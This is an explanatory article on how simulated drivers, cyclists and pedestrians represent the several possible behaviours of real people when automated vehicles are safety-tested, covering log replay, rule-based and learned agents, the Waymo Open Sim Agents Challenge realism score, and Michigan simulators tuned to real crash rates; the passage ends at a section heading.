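# Multimodal human behaviour in simulated traffic for testing automated vehicles

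## Simulated road users and their possible actions

Traffic simulation tests an automated vehicle's driving software in a computer model of a road, among software-controlled drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. The vehicle running this software is the test vehicle, and the other road users are sim agents. In a given traffic situation, a real person might do any of several things. Whether sim agents must show the same variety for a safety test to be valid depends on what the simulator is for and how its agents work.

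Driving a fleet of cars on real roads remains the industry's standard test, but *On Learning Closed-Loop Probabilistic Multi-Agent Simulator* (2025) describes it as expensive, time-consuming and hard to reproduce. Developers use simulators partly to avoid these problems, since a simulator can repeat the same junction with the same traffic for each new software version. It can also stage rare events every day, such as a car cutting across three lanes of a freeway, which may not happen for months on the road. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, uses its simulator both to train and to test its driving software, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports tens of billions of simulated miles alongside those on the road.

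Developers can also use simulation to estimate how safe an automated vehicle is. In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) describe Monte Carlo trials as one of the most promising uses of simulation. In these trials, the developer runs scenes many times with random variation and counts how often something goes wrong. This rate depends on how often the sim agents take each action, as well as on which actions they can take.

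### What a recorded scene contains

Many simulators start from recorded traffic, and a common source is the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Waymo's documentation, *Motion*, lists 103,354 segments of 20 seconds each, which Waymo has cut into overlapping nine-second windows. Each window has ten states a second, with ten for the past second, one for the present and 80 for the next eight seconds.

A window holds a map, the traffic signals and a set of tracks. The map gives lane centres, lane and road boundaries, crosswalks, speed bumps and stop signs as lines and shapes in metres. Each track gives the position, velocity, heading and size of one vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian at every step, with a flag for steps with no measurement. Simulators of this kind move boxes around a map without producing camera images, which saves a great deal of computing. The tracks don't include goals or intentions, so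 a driver's intentions have to be inferred from how the car moved.

Montali and colleagues used this dataset to build the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC), the main public benchmark for sim agents. Entrants receive the map and the first second of a scene, and must simulate the next eight seconds 32 times for up to 128 road users. Each simulated future of the whole scene is called a rollout.

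### A left turn with three outcomes

A test vehicle is driving straight through a junction with no separate signal for turning traffic, and an oncoming human driver wants to turn left across its path. Suppose that, at this distance and speed, such drivers wait 70% of the time, turn first 27% of the time, and in the remaining 3% start to turn, lose their nerve and stop in the test vehicle's lane. These percentages are invented for illustration.

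Modes are distinct behaviours that are all real possibilities in the same situation, such as waiting, turning first or stopping halfway. A situation with more than one mode, or a model that represents more than one, is multimodal. Engineers also use the word in a different sense, for a vehicle that combines cameras, lidar and radar. Small differences do not make a new mode, so a driver who stops half a metre earlier or later is still waiting. A model cannot cover two modes by averaging them, because the average of a car that stayed back and a car that crossed is a car standing in the middle of the lane.

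A recording of a driver at a junction shows only one of the actions the driver could have taken. Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the task description for the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC), notes that this is true throughout the dataset: people may act differently from the same starting situation, but each history comes with a single recorded future. WOSAC's realism score, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how probable that recorded future is under the distribution of simulated futures.

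### Who moves whom

When driving software is tested in simulation, it steers the test vehicle and the simulator moves all other road users. According to *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture* (2026), developers usually model the test vehicle in high detail and the surrounding traffic more simply. WOSAC requires entrants to supply one model for the test vehicle and another for the rest of the traffic. Neither model has access to the other's next move, so that the traffic model could in principle be used to test a later release of the driving software.

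However, the entrant still supplies the models for both the test vehicle and the other road users. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) object in *ReactSim-Bench* that a simulator controlling every vehicle can keep them from colliding because it always predicts the test vehicle's motion correctly. It loses that advantage when someone else's software drives the test vehicle.

The simplest way to move sim agents is log replay, in which every road user repeats its recorded track whatever the test vehicle does. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video in which the traffic is "completely indifferent to your actions". Replay is as realistic as possible while the test vehicle also repeats its recorded motion, but it can become unrealistic when the test vehicle does something different. For example, if a recorded driver turned left because the recorded car had slowed down, the simulated driver still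 turns even if the test vehicle has not slowed.

Zhang and colleagues tested log replay on 2,636 scenes from nuPlan, another driving dataset, giving the test vehicle a different but physically feasible path in each. The test vehicle collided with at least one sim agent in 83.46% of the scenes, and in 98.14% the time left before an impact fell below half a second. The researchers chose scenes and paths that force a conflict, so these figures do not estimate how often replay fails in an ordinary test, but they do show that it fails almost every time the test vehicle does something that calls for a response.

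Rule-based agents respond to surrounding traffic according to a formula. The best known, the Intelligent Driver Model, sets a car's acceleration from its distance to the car ahead and the difference in their speeds. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) presents a simulator of the same name that includes such agents. They follow the recorded path and change only their speed along it, so they brake behind a stopped car that a replayed vehicle would hit. But the same situation always produces the same acceleration. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) concludes that such rules capture traffic in the aggregate but have difficulty reproducing the variability of individual drivers.

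Montali and colleagues note that log replay makes other road users look far more aggressive than they are, while rule-based agents are too accommodating. In the left-turn example, replay would have the turning driver do the same thing whatever the test vehicle did, and a rule would give the driver one fixed reaction to it. Neither method would reproduce the 70%, 27% and 3% split between the driver's possible actions.

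### Building a rollout step by step

Learned behaviour models can contain them. Such a model estimates, from many recordings, what a road user is likely to do next. In mathematical terms it is a conditional distribution:

p(next movement | map, past states of all agents)

This is the probability of each possible next movement, given the map and what all road users have done so far. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* that researchers usually make the output a probability because human behaviour is uncertain and multimodal. A model that predicts only one movement is the special case in which that movement has probability 1.

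The simulator turns this distribution into a rollout by drawing from it again and again:

1. It loads the map and the recorded first second of every track.
2. The test vehicle's software computes the vehicle's next state from the map and all states so far.
3. From the same information, the behaviour model computes a distribution over the next movement of each sim agent, and the simulator draws one movement at random according to the probabilities.
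4. The simulator moves everyone, adds the new states to the history and goes back to step 2. After 80 rounds it has eight seconds of traffic.

The probability of the whole rollout is the product of the probabilities at each step, the test vehicle's and the sim agents' alike:

p(rollout | map, first second) = ∏ₜ p(test vehicle's state at t | map, all states before t) × p(sim agents' states at t | map, all states before t)

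The left turn shows how separate draws produce a mode. In a simplified version, the driver's decision takes two draws. In the first, the model gives 70% to holding back and 30% to moving off. If the driver holds back, they wait. If they move off, the car is already over the line at the second draw, and the model now gives 90% to completing the turn and 10% to stopping. Turning first then has a probability of 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, and stopping in the lane 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03. In a working simulator, the decision is spread over dozens of movements lasting a tenth of a second each, none of them labelled "wait" or "turn", so the mode is visible only in the finished path.

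This procedure runs in closed loop, meaning that each step starts from states the simulation itself has produced, so the test vehicle and the sim agents react to one another. In open loop, prediction or training always starts from recorded states. An open-loop check of the left-turn model would give it the recorded first second and compare its forecast for the next eight seconds with the recording. Usage varies, and Waymo's engineers call log replay "open-loop simulation".

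A model trained in open loop learns only from places where real people drove. In a closed-loop rollout, its own small errors become part of its next input. If a simulated car drifts slightly towards the kerb, into a position that is rare in the recordings, the model's next estimate is a little worse and the car drifts further. This move into states that were rare in training is called distribution shift. The test vehicle adds to it whenever it goes somewhere the recorded driver did not.

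Montali and colleagues tested Wayformer, a motion-prediction model trained in open loop, as a sim agent. When the simulated road users always followed the most probable plan and replanned ten times a second, their distance from their recorded positions, averaged over all steps of the rollout, was 6.8 metres. Replanning twice a second reduced this to 2.5 metres, because errors had fewer chances to compound when they switched plans less often. However, a sim agent that replans twice a second may take up to half a second to respond to the test vehicle.

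### Where the variety comes from

Drivers differ from one another, so the 70% in the example might be cautious people who always wait at such a gap and the 27% bold people who always go. Each driver might instead be undecided and wait seven times out of ten. Or the percentages might reflect only the uncertainty of a model trained on too few left turns.

Roadside observation tends to mix up differences between drivers with changes in a single driver's behaviour. *Situation-Aware Left-Turning Connected and Automated Vehicle Operation at Signalized Intersections* (2019) cites a Californian study with 1,573 observations, in which 15% of the gaps that drivers accepted were no longer than 4.1 seconds, 50% were no longer than 6 seconds and 80% were no longer than 8.6 seconds. Differences in boldness between drivers, changes in individual drivers' choices, and the mix of available gaps could each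 have produced this wide spread.

Separating differences between drivers from variation in one driver's choices requires showing the same driver the same gap repeatedly. Bontje and Zgonnikov (2024), in *Are you sure?*, did this with 17 people in a driving simulator. Each driver stopped at a junction behind a truck. When the truck pulled away, an oncoming car came into view, 70 or 90 metres away and 5.5 or 6.5 seconds from arriving, and the driver pressed a button for "go" or "wait". Every driver saw each of the four combinations of distance and time 20 times. The chance of "go" rose with both distance and time. The analysis included a separate baseline for each driver, so that steady differences between people were not mistaken for effects of the gap.

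*Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula, 2022) offers an explanation of how one driver can respond differently to the same gap. It models the left-turn decision as noisy evidence accumulation, in which a running tally moves up or down, with random noise, until it reaches an upper limit ("go") or a lower one ("wait"). In Bontje and Zgonnikov's fitted version, the tally tends upwards when the time gap in seconds plus 0.109 times the distance in metres exceeds 14.0, and downwards when the sum is lower. For their four gaps, this sum starts at about 13.1, 14.1, 15.3 and 16.3. At 14.1 the evidence at first favours neither answer, so the decision depends much more on noise. However, the model uses one set of parameters for all 17 drivers, so part of what it treats as noise may be differences between them.

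In a single pass through the junction, only the total probability of each action matters to the test vehicle. In a longer encounter, it also matters why the actions vary, because a bold driver should stay bold for the whole rollout, while an undecided one may switch actions from one moment to the next.

*Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the behaviour itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge, often because there is too little training data or it is too uniform. *Stochasticity in Motion* (2024) separates the two with an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task. In this method, epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of the group's pooled forecast minus the average entropy of the members' separate forecasts, where entropy is a standard measure of how spread out a distribution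 is.

If the pooled forecast of two models for the left turn is 50% wait and 50% turn, its entropy is one bit. If each model gives 50% to either outcome, each also has an entropy of one bit. The difference between the pooled entropy and the models' average entropy is then zero, and all the uncertainty comes from the driver's behaviour. If one model is certain that the driver waits and the other is certain that the driver turns, each has an entropy of zero, and the whole bit comes from a lack of knowledge about the driver. A simulator that draws from the pooled forecast would produce the same mixture of waiting and turning in both cases, but in the second there may be no driver who behaves that way. More recordings of left turns would reduce the uncertainty in the second case but would not make an undecided driver more predictable.

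## What tests miss when each road user has one behaviour

Drivers in Bontje and Zgonnikov's experiment could choose only between "go" and "wait". Two other research groups gave people more freedom. They rebuilt recorded scenes in simulators and had several people each steer from the same starting point.

In *BranchOut*, Kim, Yin and colleagues (2025) recorded people driving the same scenes repeatedly. They turned scenes from nuScenes, a dataset of city drives recorded with cameras, into photorealistic 3D models that a person can drive through. Each participant drove a scene five times, and the researchers collected 15 new paths per scene. To check that people drove normally in the simulator, they compared these paths with the original recording. At three seconds the gap was 0.79 metres, against 0.93 metres in a virtual copy of the scene modelled by hand. Because participants repeated each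 scene, the paths show variation both between drivers and in a single driver's choices.

In *The Garden of Forking Paths*, Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2019) collected several possible paths for each pedestrian. They recreated seven places from real video footage in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and picked 127 pedestrians with about three plausible destinations each, such as a parked car or the door of a building. A volunteer watched the first five seconds of the scene, then steered the pedestrian to a given destination within 10.4 seconds without hitting anyone. Ten volunteers produced 750 paths, an average of 5.9 per pedestrian.

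Both datasets show that one past can lead to several reasonable futures, but neither shows how often people choose each one. Liang and colleagues assigned the destinations themselves and kept only paths without a collision, so their data contain no mistakes. Kim and colleagues left the choice to the driver, but 16 paths per scene are too few to catch rare behaviour. If 3% of drivers did something unusual and each path were an independent draw, about 60% of scenes would contain no example of it.

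### Replayed and rule-based traffic

A simulated road user can end up with a single behaviour because the simulator replays a recording, applies a fixed rule, uses a learned model that outputs an average, or always takes the most likely movement from a learned model. Each of these methods distorts a safety test differently.

Log replay produces false alarms. If the test vehicle brakes for a pedestrian one second earlier than the recorded car did, the replayed car behind drives into it without reacting. An engineer who trusted that result might make the software brake later, which would be less safe. Replay can also hide a danger, because a driver who waited to turn in the recording still waits when the test vehicle leaves a gap that would tempt many people to go.

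*Apollo World* (2026) describes the simulator of Baidu, the Chinese company behind the driverless taxi service Apollo Go. When agents that react to the test vehicle replaced replayed ones, 86.54% or 93.68% of the collisions disappeared, depending on the set-up. Most of those collisions were probably false alarms caused by replay, though agents that gave way too easily would also have removed them.

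Reactive agents are an improvement only if they react as people would. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trained a driving model among replayed traffic, reactive traffic and an even mixture of the two, then counted its collisions over six-second rollouts. Reactive traffic generally gave better results, but its advantage shrank when the simulation replanned every half second. Between the fourth and sixth seconds, the model trained among replayed vehicles did better. The paper's explanation is that reactive agents can drift or become passive over several seconds, while replayed ones keep driving as assertively as the people in the recording.

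Rule-based agents have the same weakness in a stronger form, so a test vehicle can push into small gaps among them every time without consequence. In *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2021) measured how much this can mislead a test. They drove the same simulated test vehicle through two kinds of traffic on a three-lane highway, with five million 400-metre runs (about 1.2 million miles) in each.

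In the first kind of simulation, SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, moved the other cars using the Intelligent Driver Model, with settings fitted to recorded driving. The test vehicle had no accidents. The second kind drew each car's actions from tables of how often people take each action in a given situation, such as a certain speed and distance to the car ahead. These tables came from about 8,200 hours of recorded highway driving. The same test vehicle had 276 accidents in this second simulation.

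SUMO's developers designed its traffic to be accident-free, so the zero is not evidence about the vehicle. Fitting the rule to recorded data did not solve the problem, because the simulated cars still kept to a narrow range of speeds and gaps. Yan and colleagues measured the mismatch between simulated and recorded traffic with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For the gaps between cars, the distance was 0.659 with the fitted rule and 0.197 with their own method. For speeds, it was 0.755 and 0.147 respectively.

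The 276 accidents do not measure real risk either. They amount to one per 4,500 miles, a far higher rate than human drivers have, and the test vehicle was a simple rule-based model. Yan and colleagues checked their traffic against real speeds, gaps and lane changes, but not real accidents. Their experiment does show that the choice of simulated traffic can decide whether a vehicle appears to have any accidents.

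### The average movement and the most likely movement

Learned models can lose variety because of how developers train them. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, in which a model learns to output the action a person took in each recorded situation. Rahmani and colleagues note that when the action is continuous, such as a steering angle, developers usually train the model to minimise the mean squared error.

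Suppose a van blocks the road, and half of the recorded drivers pass it 2 metres to the left of its centre and half 2 metres to the right. If the model outputs a sideways position a, its average squared error is

½(a − 2)² + ½(a + 2)² = a² + 4

The average squared error is smallest at a = 0, which leads straight into the van. The error there is 4, compared with 8 for either safe path. If 70% of drivers passed on one side, the best output would be 0.8 metres to that side, which still hits the van. More recordings would not help, since they only bring the model closer to the exact average.

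In the left-turn example from the previous section, suppose that after three seconds 70% of cars are still waiting, 27% went first and are 20 metres along their path, and 3% set off but hesitated and stopped after 5 metres. The average is 5.55 metres, so if every simulated driver followed the average, they would all end up roughly where only 3% of real drivers stop. The test vehicle would face an obstruction in its lane at almost every left turn, and its software would look much more dangerous than it is.

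A model avoids averaging if it assigns a probability to each entry in a list of possible movements. Baidu's simulator does this with 2,048 short movements each for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, but by default it uses only the most probable one. If 70% of drivers wait in a given situation, a simulated driver that always takes the most probable movement waits every time.

The most likely movement may not belong to the most common mode. Suppose 40% of drivers hold still, which is one movement in the list, and 60% move off, split evenly between three movements with different accelerations. Each way of moving off then has a probability of only 20%, so an agent that picks the most likely movement holds still, although most drivers move off.

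Baidu reported that the rate of collisions with the test vehicle was 3.8% when agents took the most likely movement, 2.1% when they behaved as conservatively as possible and 15.6% when they behaved as aggressively as possible. A developer could therefore report rates that differ by a factor of seven for the same driving software, depending on which movement the agents take. None of the three rates would be an estimate for real traffic, which has a mix of cautious and bold drivers.

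A second feature of this simulator may also remove rare behaviour. Before applying a movement, it checks for faults such as collisions, leaving the drivable area and stalling, and a separate planner can take over the agent if it finds one. These checks are sensible because a learned agent often does such things through error rather than because a person would. But a driver who stops halfway through a left turn could also fail the check, and the test would then leave out the driver most likely to cause the vehicle trouble.

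### How each mode adds to the failure rate

The effect of a missing mode follows from a basic rule of probability. The chance that the test vehicle fails, for example by colliding, is the sum over all the things the other driver might do:

P(failure) = Σₘ p(m) × P(failure | m)

Here p(m) is the probability of mode m, and P(failure | m) is the chance of a failure when the driver behaves that way. Suppose the test vehicle never fails when the driver waits, fails in 0.2% of cases when the driver turns first, and fails in 10% of cases when the driver stops in its lane. These failure rates, like the mode shares, are invented.

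| What the oncoming driver does | Share of drivers | Failure rate of the test vehicle | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Turns first | 27% | 0.2% | 0.054% |
| Starts to turn, then stops | 3% | 10% | 0.300% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.354% |

The test vehicle would fail in 354 of 100,000 such encounters, or 0.354%. An agent that always takes the most likely action waits every time, so the simulated failure rate would be 0 however many times the developer ran the test. With the averaging agent, which always ends up in the test vehicle's lane, the rate would be near 10%, about 28 times too high.

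The rarest mode, the 3% of drivers who lose their nerve, accounts for about 85% of the failures, so the total failure rate depends heavily on how well the simulator reproduces it. If only 1.5% of simulated drivers lost their nerve and the other 1.5% waited, the total would fall to 0.204%. A much larger error in the common modes, with 37% of drivers turning first instead of 27%, would raise it only to 0.374%.

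A missing mode also distorts comparisons between versions of the software. Suppose an update reduces the failure rate against a driver who stops halfway from 10% to 2%. The total failure rate then drops from 0.354% to 0.114%, so the new version fails about a third as often at this junction. With agents that always wait, both versions have a failure rate of 0, and the developer has no reason to prefer the new one.

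Log replay with a large library of recordings includes every mode in roughly the right proportion. Among 1,000 recorded left turns of this kind, for example, about 30 would include a driver who stopped halfway. But the mode probabilities p(m) depend on what the test vehicle does. If it approaches more slowly than the recorded car, more drivers will turn first, while replay keeps the recorded proportions.

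A developer could find the fault without realistic proportions by staging the driver who stops halfway 1,000 times and observing that the software fails about 100 times. This is a good way to find a known weakness, and it is part of the case for worst-case testing. But it works only for modes that someone has thought of, and the developer still needs the 3% to know whether the weakness would cause a failure once a month or once a decade.

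Sampling behaviours in realistic proportions is also a slow way to find failures. Across the 32 rollouts of a WOSAC scene, there is a 62% chance that at least one driver stops halfway, but only an 11% chance of at least one failure. Serious events are much rarer on real roads than in this example.

### Simulators that reproduce real crash rates

For whole journeys, the sum over three modes becomes an average over everything that the surrounding traffic might do. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, write the crash rate as

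P(A) = E[P(A | x)], with x drawn from P(x)

where A is a crash, x is the traffic situation with all the actions of the other road users, and P(x) is how often each such x occurs on real roads. Monte Carlo trials estimate this rate correctly only if the simulated traffic follows P(x), and that includes the rare events in which people make mistakes.

Several simulators aim at this standard, most of them from a group at the University of Michigan. While developing an early one, a 2021 highway simulator, the researchers found that distribution shift made the cars' speeds unrealistic after a long simulation. They therefore adjusted their tables of driver behaviour as little as they could while making the long-run distribution of speeds match the recordings. All cars shared the same tables, so no driver was consistently bold or cautious.

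The next version, NeuralNDE, replaced the tables with a neural network. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, built it for a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where roadside sensors had recorded the vehicles and the police had kept reports of the crashes. At each step, the simulator works as follows:

1. The network predicts a distribution over the next actions of all vehicles, and the simulator draws one set of actions.
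2. A second component, the conflict critic, checks whether the resulting paths would bring vehicles into conflict.
3. If there is a conflict, the simulator usually passes the actions to a third component, which corrects them to safe ones. With a certain probability, it lets the dangerous behaviour go ahead.

The third step is necessary because the training data contain almost no crashes, and without this step the network produces far too many. The researchers set the probability of letting a conflict go ahead so that simulated crashes occur about as often as on the real roundabout and are of similar types.

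Over about 15,000 simulated hours, NeuralNDE produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, against 1.21 in reality. This match is weak evidence that the simulator would be right elsewhere, because it is partly a result of the tuning. The other comparisons are more informative. The simulator also came close to the real distribution of crash severity and to the time gaps between vehicles that narrowly missed each other. The comparison most relevant to modes is how near an approaching car was when drivers at the entrance gave way. Some drivers gave way only to very close cars and others to distant ones. Yan and colleagues found that NeuralNDE reproduced this spread and matched the real distribution much better than SUMO did.

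The same group has since moved from a roundabout to larger road networks. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *TeraSim*, point out that most learned simulators cover only short periods, such as eight seconds, or particular regions. Their open-source simulator runs continuous traffic and adds dangerous behaviours, which they call adversities. Each adversity has a trigger condition, a resulting behaviour and a probability. For example, a car approaching a much slower one within 20 metres may, with a small probability, fail to brake. The developers can adjust these probabilities until the simulated accidents match crash statistics.

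Liu and colleagues base the dangerous behaviours on research into why people crash. At each step, every simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest road users for a while. Depending on where this happens, it can lead to a red-light violation, a dangerous cut-in or a failure to give way. Noticing and overlooking are in effect two modes of behaviour with very unequal shares. To set these shares, the researchers estimate how much each kind of error contributes to each type of crash, then scale the error probabilities until the simulated mix of crashes fits the real one. They assume that the number of crashes an error causes is proportional to its frequency. Since that holds only for small changes, they at most halve or double each probability before rerunning the simulation and adjusting again.

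Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied the method to a model of Mcity, the university's test track, which has six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan crash records from 2016 to 2021. Here, too, tuning explains much of the agreement. The comparison also matches a small simulated town with a whole state, and the researchers had no real data for checking the density, speed and waiting times of the simulated traffic.

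At three crashes per million miles, even a fast simulator would spend nearly all its time on uneventful driving. Liu and colleagues reduce this time with importance sampling, which simulates dangerous behaviours more often than they occur on the road and gives each one less weight in the result. In the left-turn example, a developer could let the driver stop halfway in 50% of runs instead of 3%. Each of these runs would count as 0.03 / 0.50 = 0.06 of a run, and each of the others as 0.97 / 0.50 = 1.94. Out of 1,000 runs, the 500 with a driver who stops would produce about 50 failures, which count as 3.0 after weighting. The other 500 would add about 0.54. The estimate is still 3.54 failures in 1,000 runs, or 0.354%, but it now rests on about 50 observed failures instead of three or four.

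At every step, Sun and colleagues' simulator finds the vehicle that could most endanger the test vehicle, raises the probability of its dangerous manoeuvres and multiplies the run's weight by the ratio of the real probability to the raised one. They report that this reduces the testing needed by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. The weights correct for the raised probabilities, but not for errors in the original model of human behaviour. If that model gives a behaviour half its true probability, the weighted result carries the same error.

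Liu and colleagues used this method to test Autoware, an open-source driving system, and estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Errors in the traffic model alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap, but the model's accuracy would matter much more for a system whose crash rate is close to that of human drivers. The researchers also found that Autoware sometimes stopped unexpectedly in roundabouts, a fault that its developers fixed after the researchers reported it.

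Outside the Michigan group, *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) models the random part of driving behaviour with a shifted power law, a distribution in which extreme deviations are rare but much more likely than under a bell curve. In simulation, this model gave crash rates consistent with real ones for both human-driven and automated vehicles, with no correction to fit crash data. A model with a bell curve consistently gave too few crashes. If the result holds up on other roads, it is stronger evidence than a match obtained by tuning a model to crash data.

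Other work uses crash records to shape simulated behaviour as well as its frequency. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, which looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated road users. The paper starts from the premise that existing simulations of dangerous situations are biased in how people behave, how vehicles move and how often events happen.

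A simulator can have the correct crash rate but the wrong modes, because different mixtures of behaviour can produce the same rate. Suppose 3% of oncoming drivers in one simulator stop in the lane, and human drivers hit them 10% of the time. In another, 6% stop but leave more room, and human drivers hit them 5% of the time. Both produce a human crash rate of 0.3%. Driving software that fails to recognise stopped cars, and hits them however much room they leave, would crash in 3% of encounters in the first simulator and 6% in the second. Checks on near-misses, crash types and yielding, such as those for NeuralNDE, reduce this ambiguity because a wrong mixture has to match several distributions at once.

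The crash records come from traffic in which people mostly interacted with other people. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that human drivers may behave differently towards an automated vehicle. If more drivers turned in front of a car because they expected it to brake, the share of each mode would change, but a simulator tuned to past crashes would still use the old shares.

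## Scoring variety against a single recording

The Michigan researchers could check their simulators against crash records, but for most learned sim agents the only evidence of how people behave in a scene is a single recording of a few seconds. If the recorded driver waited at the left turn, there is no way to tell from the recording whether 70% or 99% of drivers would have done the same.

A low collision rate does not prove realism, as Montali and colleagues note, because agents that never move never collide. The distance between simulated and recorded paths is also a poor test, because it counts a simulated driver who turns first as an error whenever the recorded driver happened to wait.

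WOSAC scores how probable the recording is under the rollouts. A single recording cannot show whether a model is right to give waiting a probability of 70%. That takes many recordings, and about 70% of the recorded drivers should have waited across all the scenes where the model gives that probability.

### From 32 rollouts to one score

Under the original rules, which Montali and colleagues describe, the calculation has five steps:

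1. The entrant's model produces the 32 rollouts of a scene, each 80 steps long. It can ignore any road user who appears after the start.
2. Waymo's code measures nine features of each scored road user, both in the rollouts and in the recording. Four describe motion: speed, acceleration, angular speed (how fast the heading changes) and angular acceleration. Three describe interaction: the distance to the nearest object, whether a collision happens, and the time until the road user would hit the one ahead if neither changed speed. Two describe the map: the distance to the road edge and whether the road user leaves the road.
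3. For each feature, the code sorts the simulated values into a histogram and turns the counts into probabilities. It pools all time steps, so the speed histogram for one driver contains 32 × 80 = 2,560 values.
4. The code looks up the probability of the recorded value at each step, averages the logarithms of these probabilities and converts the average back into a likelihood. Collisions and road departures have only one yes-or-no value per rollout, so their likelihood is roughly the share of rollouts that agree with the recording.
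5. A weighted average of the nine likelihoods gives the score for the scene, and the average over all scenes is the realism score. The test set has 44,520 such scenes.

Suppose the recorded driver at the left turn stands still for four seconds and then drives for four, and the speed histogram has two bins, "standing" and "moving". If the simulated driver is standing in 60% of the pooled steps, the likelihood is √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.49. If the simulated driver stands still in all 32 rollouts, the "moving" bin is empty. The code adds a count of 0.1 to each bin to avoid a probability of zero, and the likelihood falls to about 0.006. A model's score therefore drops sharply if its rollouts never include something the recorded driver did.

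Thirty-two exact copies of the recording would score √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5 in this example. The score is below 1 because pooling the steps discards their order. Montali and colleagues pool them so that a simulated driver need not brake at exactly the same moment as the recorded one. As a result, copies of the real recordings had a realism score of 0.765, which they treat as a practical upper limit. The copies had a likelihood of 0.561 for speed and 0.329 for acceleration, but almost exactly 1 for collisions and road departures.

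The score also depends on how its parts are weighted. In 2023, collisions and road departures counted double, so each made up about 18% of the total. *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, a later analysis by Cornelisse, puts them at 25% each and the four motion features at only 20% together. At those weights, half the score depends on two yes-or-no events that are rare in the recordings.

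### Why scores from different years do not compare

Waymo has changed the calculation several times, and keeps the old scores on separate leaderboards.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 2023, V0 | Original rules, used for the results of the 2023 competition |
| 2023, V1 | More accurate detection of collisions and road departures, from 5 December 2023 |
| 2024 | Smoother estimates of speed and acceleration, rounded capsules instead of boxes for collision checks, a fix for false road departures at overpasses, and new histogram bins |
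| 2025 | Red-light violations as an additional feature, and time to collision measured for vehicles only |

The first change appears on Waymo's *Sim Agents (v0)* page, and the later ones are on Waymo's 2024 and 2025 challenge pages.

An agent that keeps its last speed and heading scored 0.238 in 2023, while *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists a constant-velocity agent at 0.3985 under the 2025 rules. Such an agent learns nothing, so nearly all of the rise must come from the scoring. The best models now score above 0.78, higher than a perfect copy scored in 2023. In *Do LLM Modules Generalize?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) expected the change from the 2024 to the 2025 rules alone to raise scores by 0.014, more than twice the gap between the first and eleventh models in a recent comparison.

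Waymo has also tightened its entry rules. Some methods in the 2023 competition did not run fully in closed loop. One replanned only every two seconds, and another produced eight-second paths in a single pass. The 2024 rules require closed-loop simulation with at least one new prediction per second. Waymo's staff check this by reading code and papers and talking to the entrants, because they cannot tell from the uploaded rollouts how a model made them.

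### Copying the most likely future or sampling several

In 2023, Montali and colleagues compared two ways of generating 32 rollouts with Wayformer, the motion-prediction model whose drift they also studied. For each road user, Wayformer proposes several possible paths and gives each a probability. In one version, every road user followed its most likely path, and the researchers submitted 32 copies of the resulting rollout. In the other, they sampled each road user's path according to the probabilities, so the rollouts differed. They ran both versions with replanning twice a second and ten times a second.

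| Replanning rate | Futures | Realism score | Average distance from the recording | minADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per second | Identical | 0.425 | 2.50 m | 2.50 m |
| 2 per second | Varied | 0.472 | 2.59 m | 1.69 m |
| 10 per second | Identical | 0.291 | 6.82 m | 6.82 m |
| 10 per second | Varied | 0.365 | 6.87 m | 5.76 m |

The last column, minADE, is the distance from the recording to the closest simulated path. Sampling raised the realism score by 0.047 at the lower replanning rate and by 0.074 at the higher one. Since the network was the same, the gain came entirely from how the simulator used its output. All nine features improved at both rates, including collisions, although the road users drew their paths independently of one another. The average rollout was slightly further from the recording than without sampling, but the closest one was much nearer.

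How often the model replanned affected the score more than variety did. Going from two to ten plans a second lowered the score by 0.134 with identical futures and by 0.107 with varied ones. Varied futures at ten plans a second scored lower than identical futures at two, so in this model drift did more harm than the loss of variety.

However, the experiment does not show that Wayformer's modes were the right ones or had the right probabilities. A histogram built from 32 identical rollouts has few filled bins, so spreading the values out in almost any way makes the recorded value more likely to fall into a filled bin. Another baseline supports this explanation. On the validation set, adding random noise to the constant-velocity agent raised its score from 0.237 to 0.271. This gain of 0.034 is about 70% of the 0.049 that Wayformer gained from sampling on the same set, although the noise contains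 no information about whether a driver will yield.

Wayformer also moved the test vehicle, so the experiment included no outside driving software. The experiment supports sampling paths over always taking the most likely one when the aim is to resemble recorded traffic. It did not measure whether safety tests among the varied agents give a more accurate failure rate, though the left-turn calculation gives a reason to expect they would if the probabilities are right.

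### Other ways to measure variety

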